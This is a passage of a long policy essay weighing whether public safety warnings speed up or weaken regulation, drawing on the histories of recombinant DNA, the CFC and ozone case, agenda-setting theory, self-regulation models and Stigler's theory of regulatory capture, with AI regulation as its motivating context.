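# Does Public Safety Advocacy Speed Up or Slow Down the Regulation of a Technology?

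## What the question asks and how an answer could be tested

Scientists, companies and campaigners sometimes warn the public about a new technology before any law covers it. People who study technology policy disagree about how these warnings affect the law. A warning may lead legislators to act sooner. It may also lead researchers to adopt their own rules, which makes legislation look unnecessary, or it may start a fight that leaves the technology less regulated than it would otherwise have been. The question matters in practice to artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, some of whom think their own field is dangerous and have to decide how strongly to warn the public.

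The best-known precedent seems to support both the view that safety advocacy slows regulation and the view that it speeds it up. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms), which they had voluntarily halted the summer before. Two of the organisers, Berg and Singer, considered the public debate a success in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) because the United States had avoided restrictive national legislation. Donald Fredrickson, who ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the controversy, wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that the scientists had jeopardised the freedom their work depended on by restricting themselves, and that towns, states and Congress were soon debating bills to govern laboratories.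 Members of Congress had introduced 16 such bills by 1978, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

Part of this conflict is over what counts as regulation. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) lists avoiding regulation among the meeting's effects, because the resulting guidelines were only NIH recommendations that laboratories had to follow to receive NIH money. A laboratory that lost its grant for a breach might still have considered them regulation. Asilomar produced regulation within a day if conditions of funding count, but never did if only an act of Congress counts.

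### The terms

Visible safety advocacy means public warnings or campaigns about a technology's dangers, whether they come from scientists, companies or outside groups. For example, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in July 1974 asking biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments. The term does not cover private advice to officials. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) recounts a case of such advice, in which the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to alert policymakers to the atomic bomb before one existed.

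A binding rule is a requirement that a public authority can enforce with penalties, permits or the loss of funding. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, created one by making the NIH guidelines local law. By this definition, the grant condition was also a binding rule for laboratories that depended on federal money, but not for companies, which followed the guidelines voluntarily.

Self-governance means rules that a research field or industry writes and applies to itself. Many AI companies have published safety frameworks, in which they set danger thresholds and promise particular precautions once a model crosses them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observes that only time will show whether these promises lead to real accountability. Self-governance can also become a binding rule with little change in wording. The Asilomar text began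 as an agreement among scientists, the NIH made it a condition of its grants, and Cambridge then put the NIH version into an ordinance.

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a looser definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, almost every law is a case of capture. Under the narrower definition, which is close to the one in *Brainrot* (2026), anyone who alleges capture must show that the public lost something. Cigarette regulation fits the narrower definition fairly well. According to Bommasani and colleagues, tobacco companies drowned out independent research linking smoking to disease, while weaker federal rules overrode stronger state measures (federal preemption).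 *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture can happen without bribery. Officials who know little about a technology ask the people who know it best, and many of those people work for the companies.

Regulation is premature when officials write rules before they understand the risk well enough to target them, so that the rules cost more or protect less than later ones would. Berg and Singer give the example of genetically engineered crops. Regulators set special criteria for these crops when the technique itself seemed alarming. In 1995 they still demanded more of a plant with one precise, known alteration than of a conventionally bred plant that probably carried several unknown ones.

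It is hard to prove that a rule came too early, because the claim compares the actual rule with a better one that somebody would have written later, and the chance to write it may never come. Bommasani and colleagues describe the opposite problem, waiting too long, in the case of the internet. Its first protocols served a small and trusting community. Academics were pressing for better security in the 1970s, but officials responded to incidents one at a time, and by the time the network became commercial its weaknesses were locked in. The officials had missed a policy window, a short period in which public attention, a ready proposal and political will coincide.

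### Five outcomes that can move separately

"Speeding up regulation" can refer to changes in at least five things, which need not change in the same direction.

1. When the first binding rule arrives. For recombinant DNA, interim grant conditions came in February 1975, official NIH guidelines in June 1976, and a federal statute never.
2. How strict it is. The first NIH guidelines prohibited some lines of research outright. By 1980 the agency had moved nearly all experiments to its lowest level of concern.
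3. What form it takes. A legislature can demand a licence or a published safety plan, or it can leave the matter to the courts. When a student's program spread to between 5 and 10 percent of all internet-connected machines in a day in 1988, prosecutors reached for an existing law on computer fraud.
4. Who writes it. Scientists drafted the Asilomar guidelines. A bill from Senator Edward Kennedy would have given the regulation of laboratories to an 11-member commission with a majority of non-scientists.
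5. Whether it lasts. President Biden's executive order on AI covered the large general-purpose models until his successor rescinded it.

Advocacy could bring regulation sooner but make it less effective, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a new household battery causes 100 fires a year. Without advocacy, a regulator would study the fires and introduce a licensing scheme at the start of year six, which would prevent 60 of them a year. Instead, forty chemists publish an open letter in year two, newspapers cover it, and the legislature wants a law before the session ends. None of its staff understand battery chemistry, so the manufacturers' association supplies a draft. The law takes effect at the start of year three, requires each company to publish a safety plan, and prevents 10 fires a year.

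The chemists succeeded by the first measure, since the law came three years early. Over ten years it prevents 80 fires, whereas the licensing scheme would have prevented 300. But that comparison assumes the early law blocks the scheme, perhaps because it forbids further rules or because legislators think they have dealt with batteries. If the scheme still arrives in year six, the two laws together prevent 330 fires, and the letter did some good. So judging whether the chemists helped requires knowing what happened to the stronger rule, as well as the date and strength of the first law.

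### Why cause is hard to establish

As a technology advances, warnings about it become more common, but officials also have more reasons to act even without warnings. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much simpler way to splice genes, which many more laboratories could use, and concern among scientists grew. If Congress had passed a law in 1977, the spread of the technique could have caused both the alarm and the law, even if the alarm had no effect on the law.

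Accidents also make it harder to isolate the effect of advocacy. If a law follows a warning and then a disaster, the disaster alone may explain the law, or the people who gave the warning may have had a draft ready that passed because of the disaster. Recombinant DNA is a useful case partly because there was no accident. Berg and Singer knew of no documented hazard to public health after 20 years and millions of experiments.

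Nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning, so even people who lived through the same events disagree about its effect. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, was calling the affair a "tactical mistake" by 1977. David Baltimore, another signatory, maintains that things would have gone a lot worse if the scientists had kept quiet. Historians usually try to get around this problem by process tracing, which means following a decision step by step through documents and interviews. But Wang (2026) points out that judging whether one step caused the next seems to require evidence about what would have happened otherwise, which observations of the actual case do not obviously supply.

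Famous cases also make a biased sample. Geddes gives an example from development economics in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Scholars who wanted to explain rapid growth studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, saw that all five governments had kept unions weak, and concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. When Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries for labour repression, the relationship vanished, because slow-growing countries repressed their unions just as often. It is easy to make the same mistake with scientists' warnings. People rarely remember a letter that a dozen engineers published in a trade journal and nobody answered, and historians take little interest in a routine safety rule that an agency issued without a campaign. A fair test needs both ignored warnings and rules issued without a campaign, which are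 the hardest cases to find.

Even a thorough study of one campaign can misjudge its influence. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, points out that a group may lose and still have had influence, because the outcome would have been worse for it without its efforts. Groups also work through several channels, such as direct lobbying, public campaigns and elections, and at several stages of policymaking. A researcher who looks only at the final vote will miss the influence of whoever decided what was in the proposal. These problems apply to studies of both safety campaigners and the companies that oppose them.

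### What evidence would help

The order of events is the easiest evidence to gather, and it is useful mainly for ruling out possible causes. If an agency had already drafted its rule when a warning appeared, the warning did not start the process. Similarly, a safety campaign probably did not prompt an industry to hire lobbyists if the industry had hired them before the campaign began.

Comparing governments that received the same warning is more informative, but it answers a slightly different question. Biologists in England and the United States heard the same warning in 1974. By 1991, Fredrickson noted, England had a statutory authority for recombinant DNA, while in the United States the NIH guidelines still governed its use. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* compares the American debates with those in Germany. Because all these countries received the warning, it cannot explain the differences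 between them, which must come from legal traditions, funding or politics. To learn the warning's own effect, one would want to compare them with a country that had the technique but never received the warning.

Rejected drafts show how close a law came to passing and what it would have contained. The New York legislature passed a restrictive bill on recombinant DNA, but the governor vetoed it in 1977 after furious lobbying by biologists, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). A count of enacted laws would omit this bill. The reasons a bill failed also matter. Kennedy's federal bill died in a House committee, which Xconomy attributes partly to animosity between the committee's chair and the chair of the subcommittee shaping the bill. That animosity has little to do with theories of how scientific warnings affect regulation.

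Lobbying records and the written comments that agencies invite on proposed rules can connect a group's demands to changes in a legal text. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies such comments. Private talks leave no record, and Dür warns against reading a missing document as proof that nothing happened. Interviews do not reliably fill this gap, since lobbyists may exaggerate their influence to please members or play it down to avoid provoking rivals. Companies may also get what they want without asking, and *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) notes that little is known about groups that do.

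Experiments on messages offer the cleanest test of cause. A researcher randomly assigns people to read one of several warnings, or none, and compares their support for a rule. Because the assignment is random, neither accidents nor technical progress can explain the difference. But these experiments measure opinion shortly after people read a paragraph, which is a narrower question than whether warnings help a bill get through a committee.

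With evidence of these kinds one can at least say what would embarrass each of the competing views.

| View | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Public warnings bring binding rules sooner, because officials act before damage forces them to. | Officials had begun drafting before the warning, or moved only after an accident. |
| Warnings lead a field to govern itself, and officials accept its rules in place of law. | The bills failed for reasons unconnected with the field's own rules. |
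| Warnings create a demand for rules that the regulated companies end up writing. | Successive drafts grew stricter over the companies' objections. |
| Warnings provoke a backlash, organised opposition that would otherwise have been weaker or absent, and it blocks the law. | The same opponents were spending as much before the warnings began. |
| Warnings change little, because accidents, money and technical progress drive the law. | Similar places with the same technology and accidents, but no campaign, ended up with different rules. |

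More than one of these can be true of a single technology. The battery law came sooner and the companies wrote it.

### The limits of historical analogy

Most of the evidence is historical, and AI differs from every earlier case. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and found the writers well aware that history offers no direct counterfactuals, that each case is a sample of one, and that the surviving record may be biased. She still defends the practice because an old case can supply concepts, show which approaches failed, or widen the range of policies that people are willing to discuss, and none of these uses requires the case to closely resemble AI.

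To support a causal claim, the two cases must also be alike in whatever caused the outcome. Grace thinks the cooperation of funding bodies mattered at Asilomar, but conditions on government grants have little effect on an AI company funded by investors. She also thinks that one data point may be worth having when there are so few, which seems right as long as nobody gives it the weight of several.

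The choice of cases can predetermine the conclusion. Bommasani and colleagues use six, though they concede that no two situations are entirely parallel. Early action or honest disclosure would have helped in three of them (the internet, tobacco and the energy industry), and rules worked well in the other three (pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts). None of the six involves rules that came early and proved needless, such as those in Berg and Singer's example of crops.

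Fredrickson also argued that people judging the Asilomar conference should not mention that the feared hazards never appeared, since nobody there could have known that they wouldn't. Judgments that a regulation was premature should not rely on hindsight either.

The answer can also depend on the period studied. A history of recombinant DNA that ends in late 1978 would show fear subsiding and the federal bills defeated. *Asilomar Goes Underground* covers the biotechnology companies around Boston over a longer period. It reports that local laws on recombinant DNA multiplied as the fear receded, and that the companies welcomed them because they and their investors wanted to know what the rules would be.

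## The case that public warnings bring regulation sooner

Officials know of more dangers than they have time to regulate, and public worry strongly influences which ones they take up. A warning that gets the public to worry about a technology may therefore bring regulation years sooner than one given only to other experts, which officials may not act on until people get hurt.

### How a problem reaches the agenda

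The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people who worked on American health care and transport policy. He described three mostly independent streams of activity. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that the problem stream is the issues competing for officials' attention and the policy stream is the proposed solutions. The politics stream covers who holds office, what interest groups want and what elected officials believe the public wants. A law has its best chance when somebody joins all three during a policy window. Kingdon called the people who try to do this policy entrepreneurs.

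Regulations take a long time to prepare and attention moves on quickly, so most opportunities to pass them are missed. Suppose an explosion keeps legislators interested in a chemical for nine months, but a workable bill takes eighteen months to draft and negotiate. If they start from nothing, they will lose interest when the bill is half written. If a campaign group finished a draft two years earlier, the legislators have nine months to pass it.

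Anthony Downs explained why attention fades in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). He divided the life of a public problem into five stages:

1. Experts and interest groups are alarmed, but few other people have noticed.
2. A dramatic event, or something else, alarms the public, which is also confident that the government can fix the problem quickly.
3. People learn what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Drivers dislike smog, for example, but they like their cars.
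4. Some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem, and others get bored. A newer issue takes its place.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes that officials set up during the excitement almost always survive.

Downs thought problems were most likely to go through this cycle when they hurt only a minority, when their causes benefited a majority or a powerful group, and when they offered nothing exciting to watch. A danger that has not yet hurt anyone fits this description well, so its advocates should expect to have little time to turn public attention into an institution before it fades. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) offers some support for this from the history of US government organisations, whose activity on an issue peaked during or just after the peak of public concern. This timing is what we would expect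 if concern drives government activity, although government activity can also cause concern.

Kingdon used "focusing event" as a loose term for the disasters, powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences that often get a problem noticed. Thomas Birkland narrowed it to sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal a possible harm, affect a particular place or community, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill is a standard example. Congress had long been deadlocked over oil pollution before the spill, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

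But many disasters change nothing. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings get a great deal of attention but seldom lead to new policy, and they cite research suggesting that policy windows tend to open after several events, not just one. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) argues that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but does not create a policy by itself. After the event, policy entrepreneurs hurry to link their proposals to it, while opponents try to delay action until the public starts thinking about costs, which is Downs's third stage.

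### What a warning adds

Public warnings help most obviously by describing harms that have not happened yet. Such harms do not appear in any statistics, so officials cannot treat them as problems until somebody describes them. A warning can also supply what Kingdon called a symbol, such as the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. He thought symbols mostly reinforce something people already vaguely sense, and if he was right, a warning should work best on a public that is already uneasy. A planned press conference is not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, however, because he excludes events that the participants stage.

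People who warn the public about a technology can also draft regulations for it. Even if legislators ignore the draft at first, it will be available after the next accident, when there is little time to write one. Warnings can also persuade elected officials that voters care about the issue, or divide an industry that had been united against regulation.

A public warning also affects how people interpret a later accident. DeLeo and colleagues report that events have more influence when people can claim that nobody could have foreseen them, partly because the officials responsible can then blame chance. A warning makes this excuse harder to use. That may embarrass officials into acting, but it also gives those who ignored the warning a reason to play the accident down.

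### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned in the journal *Nature* that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. According to UNEP, the United Nations' environment agency, they called for a complete ban on further releases at a press conference that September. They also worked with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a campaign group. They estimated that losing 10 percent of the ozone could cause up to 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

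The NRDC responded almost immediately, petitioning the Consumer Product Safety Commission in November 1974 to ban spray cans that used CFCs (ELR, *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges*, 1975). The industry ran full-page newspaper advertisements attacking the science, and one trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were working for the KGB.

The first binding rule came in June 1975, when Oregon banned CFCs in aerosols. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* lists the same month as the date when Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest American maker of aerosols, gave up CFCs, although its own scientists would say only that the theory "may be possible". Federal officials were slower. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) rejected the NRDC's petition in July 1975 for lack of evidence, and a government task force put off its decision until the National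 Academy of Sciences had reported. The Academy confirmed the theory in September 1976 but advised the government to postpone regulation. The Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a phase-out the next month anyway, and the CPSC eventually granted the petition. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act, and the amendments required the EPA to regulate unreasonable dangers to the ozone layer, as Rabin notes in *Ozone Depletion Revisited*. The three agencies issued the ban on non-essential aerosols in March 1978, and it began to take effect that October.

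This is strong evidence that warnings bring regulation sooner. The federal ban came three and a half years after the press conference, even though there had been no accident and nobody had yet found the hole in the ozone layer. The paper that made the hole famous came out seven years after the ban.

The ban was also cheap, because the substitutes for CFCs in spray cans cost less than CFCs did and most American manufacturers had switched before it began. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products* (1978) put releases from aerosols at 511 million pounds in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, a fall of 41 percent before the rule took effect. Companies were switching during a boycott that Molina and Rowland had called for, and several advertised against rivals that still used CFCs. The low price of substitutes explains why resistance collapsed, but not why companies wanted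 to replace a propellant that worked well.

The warning achieved much less where substitutes cost more. The ban did not cover refrigeration and air conditioning, and those industries kept disputing the science until 1988. Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden also banned CFC aerosols, but the rest of Europe did not. European manufacturers said they had no alternatives, even though the aerosols they sold in the United States were already CFC-free. World CFC production was rising again by the early 1980s.

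In March 1985, 34 countries agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and adopt suitable policies but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published their finding that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. About two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It committed them to cut certain CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993).

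The discovery of the ozone hole cannot explain the convention, but it probably helped turn the convention into binding limits. Substitutes helped too. In 1987 a team of experts assembled by the EPA estimated that replacement chemicals would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, or roughly $4 to $9 a kilogram, and that containing and recycling the existing chemicals would cost less. The 1974 warning had supplied a theory that could explain the hole, and negotiations earlier in the 1980s had already produced a framework for a treaty. This matches the situation Kingdon described, in which a proposal already exists when the event occurs.

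The discovery of the ozone hole also shows what publicity can do. Antarctic stations recorded a 20 percent loss of ozone in 1981, but nobody published it. Japanese scientists published the first report in 1984 but did not see its significance or take it to policymakers. Only Farman's later report of the same hole caused alarm. He held news conferences and blamed CFCs, which went beyond what his evidence could prove. Publicity was therefore not the only difference between the two reports, since Farman also named a cause.

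Andersen and colleagues took part in the ozone campaign and write fondly of the people who led it. They also record that few scientists or environmental authorities supported Veerabhadran Ramanathan when he reported in 1975 that CFCs were powerful greenhouse gases, and that his warning had no effect for a long time. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, calls the ozone treaty "remarkably particular", which is a reason not to treat it as typical.

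In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson lists other cases besides ozone in which scientists discovered a new way for a familiar product to do harm, including smog from car exhaust in the 1950s and the build-up of pesticides in wildlife in the 1960s. In each case, he writes, the issue became politically prominent soon after the discovery. But he also finds that controlling these harms took longer and caused more conflict than controlling harms whose mechanism people already understood. His cases are therefore better evidence that warnings get an issue onto the agenda than that they get it regulated quickly.

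### Critics who think warnings work too well

Some critics accept that warnings bring regulation sooner and object to them for that reason. Their argument often starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is new, society can control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", because people have built businesses and habits around the technology. If a campaign succeeds early, legislators can still control the technology but may regulate the wrong thing.

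Parson tested the dilemma against forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found it real but often manageable. A new technology may do harm in a familiar way. Legislators know what exhaust does before a new type of engine is in use, for example, so they can regulate the engine early without guessing. Parson expects more trouble when one name covers many different activities, as with artificial intelligence and nanotechnology. A law written around that name may cover harmless activities and miss dangerous ones. Collingridge himself recommended making choices that are easy to reverse, such as keeping several technical options open, rather than waiting. Legislators can also make the law itself easy to reverse, and some early laws mainly require companies to produce the evidence that a later law would need.

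Adam Thierer, a critic of technology regulation, goes further than Collingridge. In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), he argues that people who issue warnings typically describe a frightening situation, say that it will come about unless we act, and conclude that we must act. Advocates of cybersecurity regulation, for example, say that attacks will grow more sophisticated until one is catastrophic, that we will be exposed to it unless we regulate networks soon, and that we should therefore regulate them comprehensively. Thierer objects that the evidence for the first two steps is often weak, and that even when it is good, the conclusion doesn't follow, because education or better tools might address the danger with fewer drawbacks. These are fair tests of any warning. Molina and Rowland's warning had the same structure,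 and the National Academy of Sciences checked its premise before the federal agencies acted on it.

Thierer's next premise is that advocates exaggerate, the public demands that somebody "do something", and legislators oblige. He calls the result a technopanic. The critics share this causal claim with the advocates, but Thierer's own examples are not very good evidence for it, because the alarm did not lead to a law. In 2006 the House of Representatives passed a bill, with 410 votes, that would have banned social networking sites from schools and libraries, but it died in the Senate. Privacy groups campaigned against Gmail in 2004 because its software scanned messages to choose advertisements. Officials did nothing, and by 2012 Gmail had about 425 million users.

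Finally, Thierer thinks that fear tends to produce laws based on the precautionary principle, which requires innovators to show that a product is safe before anyone may use it. They can't, because nobody can prove that a harm will never occur. Society then loses what it would have learned by trial and error, and people go on being hurt by existing hazards that the new product might have reduced. This is a serious objection to banning products until they are proven safe. It has much less force against a duty to report accidents or publish a safety plan, which innovators can meet without proving that no harm will occur.

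Learning by trial and error also requires that people survive the errors and can undo them. Thierer accepts this for extreme cases. He would let people learn from experience with hammers, but he thinks prohibition may be right for privately owned uranium because the harm could be catastrophic. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads and cleaned them up afterwards, which Parson says worked only because the damage was neither sudden nor permanent. The ozone layer recovers slowly. By 2017 countries had phased out 99 percent of the chemicals that the treaty controls, yet Andersen and colleagues expect the layer to need until the end of the century to recover. Each year of delay in the 1970s and 1980s added to the damage.

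Anyone can call a harm irreversible, so if the claim alone were enough, the exception for uranium would cover everything. The ozone warning deserved to be taken seriously because it specified a chemical mechanism that other scientists could check. Thierer and the advocates therefore disagree partly about facts: how bad the worst plausible error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how good the evidence for it is. The answers will differ between technologies. Critics can fairly cite the first recombinant DNA rules, which prohibited experiments that turned out to be harmless.

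*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applies the argument to warnings about AI. *Law Proofing the Future* makes it more generally, claiming that the urge to legislate is usually stronger than the reasons for it. There would be much less reason for either complaint if warnings had no effect on legislation.

### What this view predicts

If warnings cause regulation, binding rules should follow prominent warnings even where no accident has occurred. They should also come soon, while the public is still paying attention, and more readily where advocates have a specific proposal and the regulated companies can comply cheaply. The American aerosol ban fits all of these predictions except perhaps the one about speed, since it took three and a half years.

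A weaker version of the argument is that warnings work only when combined with visible harm. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) takes roughly this position. It predicts that the public will demand AI regulation as documented abuses accumulate, as it did with cars and television, and that policymakers will respond. If warnings do need visible harm, a prominent one can produce no rule for years. Comparing places that had the same accident would test this, since those where advocates had a proposal ready should regulate sooner than those without one.

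## The case that public warnings delay or weaken regulation

Companies also hear public warnings, and they can respond long before a legislature does. Three arguments that warnings backfire are based on different company responses, and each leads to a different prediction. If companies regulate themselves so that a law looks unnecessary, no law passes but they behave better. If they help write a law that suits them, it may pass early and do little. If they organise to defeat a law, the public may get neither the law nor better behaviour.

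### Companies regulate themselves

Economists have long studied how a company keeps competitors out of its market, for example by building a larger factory than it needs so that any newcomer would face a price war. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) applies this reasoning to politics. The newcomers in its model are consumers who might campaign for a law. Campaigning takes time and money, so companies can keep consumers out of politics by voluntarily doing some of what the law would demand. Unlike the threat of a price war, this deters newcomers by making them better off.

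A simplified example shows how much the companies have to do. Suppose that a law would be worth 100 to campaigners, that they win half the time when they fight for it, and that organising costs them 30. If companies do nothing, fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20 on average, so the campaigners fight. Now suppose the companies voluntarily provide protection worth *v*, which the public keeps even if the campaigners fight and lose. Winning would then gain them only 100 − *v*, and fighting is worthwhile only if

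0.5 × (100 − *v*) > 30.

This is true whenever *v* is below 40, so companies that provide 40 can expect no campaign.

Suppose a public warning then makes it easier to recruit members and raise money, so that organising costs only 20. Companies now have to provide 60, because 0.5 × (100 − 60) = 20. The warning has increased the public's protection by half, but somebody who counted laws would miss this effect, because no law passes with or without the warning. A warning that improves the campaigners' chances also increases protection. If they won 80 percent of the time and organising still cost 30, companies would have to provide 62.5.

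If the companies had done nothing and the campaigners had fought, the public would have received protection worth 50 on average. People who worry about self-governance usually compare voluntary protection of 40 or 60 with the 100 that the law would have given, but the law was never certain to pass. Voluntary protection of 40 leaves the public worse off than the average of 50, although the campaigners still come out ahead because they save the cost of organising. Both groups gain if voluntary protection is 60. The case against self-governance is stronger if campaigners who lose can try again the next year, since they might eventually have won the full 100.

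The example also assumes that companies would rather provide voluntary protection than fight a campaign. Suppose each unit of protection costs them 1, and the law would cost them 150 because it would give them less choice about how to comply. A campaign with even odds of success then costs them 75 on average, so they will provide 40 or 60 units to avoid it. But if publicity cuts the cost of organising to 10, campaigners will go ahead unless they are offered at least 80 units. The companies would rather face the campaign, which produces a law half the time. In this example, companies regulate themselves when there is moderate publicity but fight when there is a great deal of it.

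Maxwell and his co-authors looked for this behaviour in data on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of how serious the threat of regulation was, and found that companies reduced their releases when membership rose. This supports the claim that organised concern changes what companies do, but it is weaker evidence that the reductions prevented any law. Membership may also have risen because the public cared more about pollution, in which case companies could have been trying to please customers rather than avoid regulation.

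This argument depends on voluntary measures reducing people's demand for a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. They described voluntary environmental programmes to each group and measured how much government regulation participants still wanted. Fairly modest programmes reduced demand for strict regulation in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

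The result for voters may not hold up. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a later attempt to repeat the study, which found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on the experiment's manipulation, the effect was less than two points out of 100. In the researchers' own work on neonicotinoids, a class of insecticide, participants who thought the problem was already being fixed did want less regulation, but something else in their response was associated with wanting more. The researchers concluded that voluntary efforts are unlikely to meaningfully change the general public's support for regulation.

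That is a serious problem for the claim that company promises make the public complacent, but it matters less for the model, because the people companies need to deter are those who would organise a campaign. Activists and officials are few and follow the subject closely, and a small change in their priorities can decide whether anyone drafts a bill.

A better objection is that voluntary measures may result from the failure to regulate rather than cause it. Thomas Lyon, who helped devise the model of deterrence, offered this rival explanation the same year in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000). He considered agreements in which a government gives companies modest technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. Other economists had treated such agreements as a cheap way to avoid clumsy regulation. Lyon showed that they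 may be a weak substitute that governments adopt once political opposition has made an environmental tax impossible. In that case we would still see voluntary measures and no law, but the measures would not have prevented the law, and abandoning them would not produce one.

Companies may also improve for reasons unrelated to politics. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* discusses the possibility that pollution is a symptom of inefficient production, so that a company that cleans up also saves money. American aerosol makers were in a similar position when they replaced CFCs with cheaper substitutes, and the federal ban came anyway. Their voluntary switch probably made the law easier to pass, because companies that had already switched had little reason to oppose it and some reason to want it imposed on their rivals.

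Self-governance can also fail because each company would prefer the others to pay for it. If a few hold back, the industry provides less than campaigners will accept and the arrangement fails. Ruohao Zhang, an agricultural economist at Penn State, thinks scrutiny by the media and campaign groups may be enough to stop companies from free-riding in voluntary pollution programmes. If so, the publicity that helps create demand for a law also helps sustain self-governance as an alternative.

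If self-governance does replace law, we would expect companies to announce their rules after legislation is threatened but before a bill comes to a vote. We would also expect them to tighten the rules as campaigners grow stronger and relax them once the threat has passed, and officials who drop a bill to cite the industry's own rules as a reason. If opponents had already killed the bill before any company promised anything, Lyon's explanation fits better.

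### Companies write the rules

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves, and that officials design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article has become the standard reference for the idea of "regulatory capture", although Stigler never used the phrase in it.

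Stigler listed four things an industry might want from a government: a subsidy, control over who may enter the market, help against competing products, and fixed prices. He thought control over entry was often worth more than money. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, and he reckoned the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But new companies would have entered the refining business to claim a share of the cash, whereas the quotas went to existing refiners. Similarly, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938.

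Stigler acknowledged that an informed public would vote such schemes down. But holding a vote on every quota would be too expensive, so voters elect representatives and give them wide discretion. A small industry that cares intensely about one rule can then get the rule it wants.

Stigler's main test used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits could have been meant simply to protect roads from damage, but railways also wanted them because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. Stigler predicted that a state would allow heavier trucks if its farmers owned many of them, if its railways mostly carried freight over long distances (where trucks were less of a threat), and if its roads were good. These factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.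 The railways' influence was clear in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck that served two or more railway stations, and therefore competed with the railway, could carry 7,000 pounds, while one that served a single station could carry 14,000.

Capture can favour smaller companies, although critics of large AI developers often accuse them of wanting rules that would shut out smaller rivals. Stigler pointed out that small firms tend to have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent.

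An essay in ProMarket for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article praises it but finds its central claim far too strong. Stigler supported the claim with two brief case studies and some basic statistics, and events soon contradicted it. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the United States abolished much of the regulation that had protected incumbents in trucking, airlines, natural gas and telecommunications. Over the same period it adopted extensive consumer and environmental rules, which his theory does not obviously explain.

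Stigler's theory also gives public warnings little role, since a powerful industry can get its regulation without them. The economist Bruce Yandle connected the two. While reviewing proposed regulations for a federal council he joined in 1976, he was surprised to find that the affected industries did not always oppose costly rules and were occasionally afraid he would succeed in removing them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this by comparing it to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of alcohol. Bootleggers, who sell it illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close.

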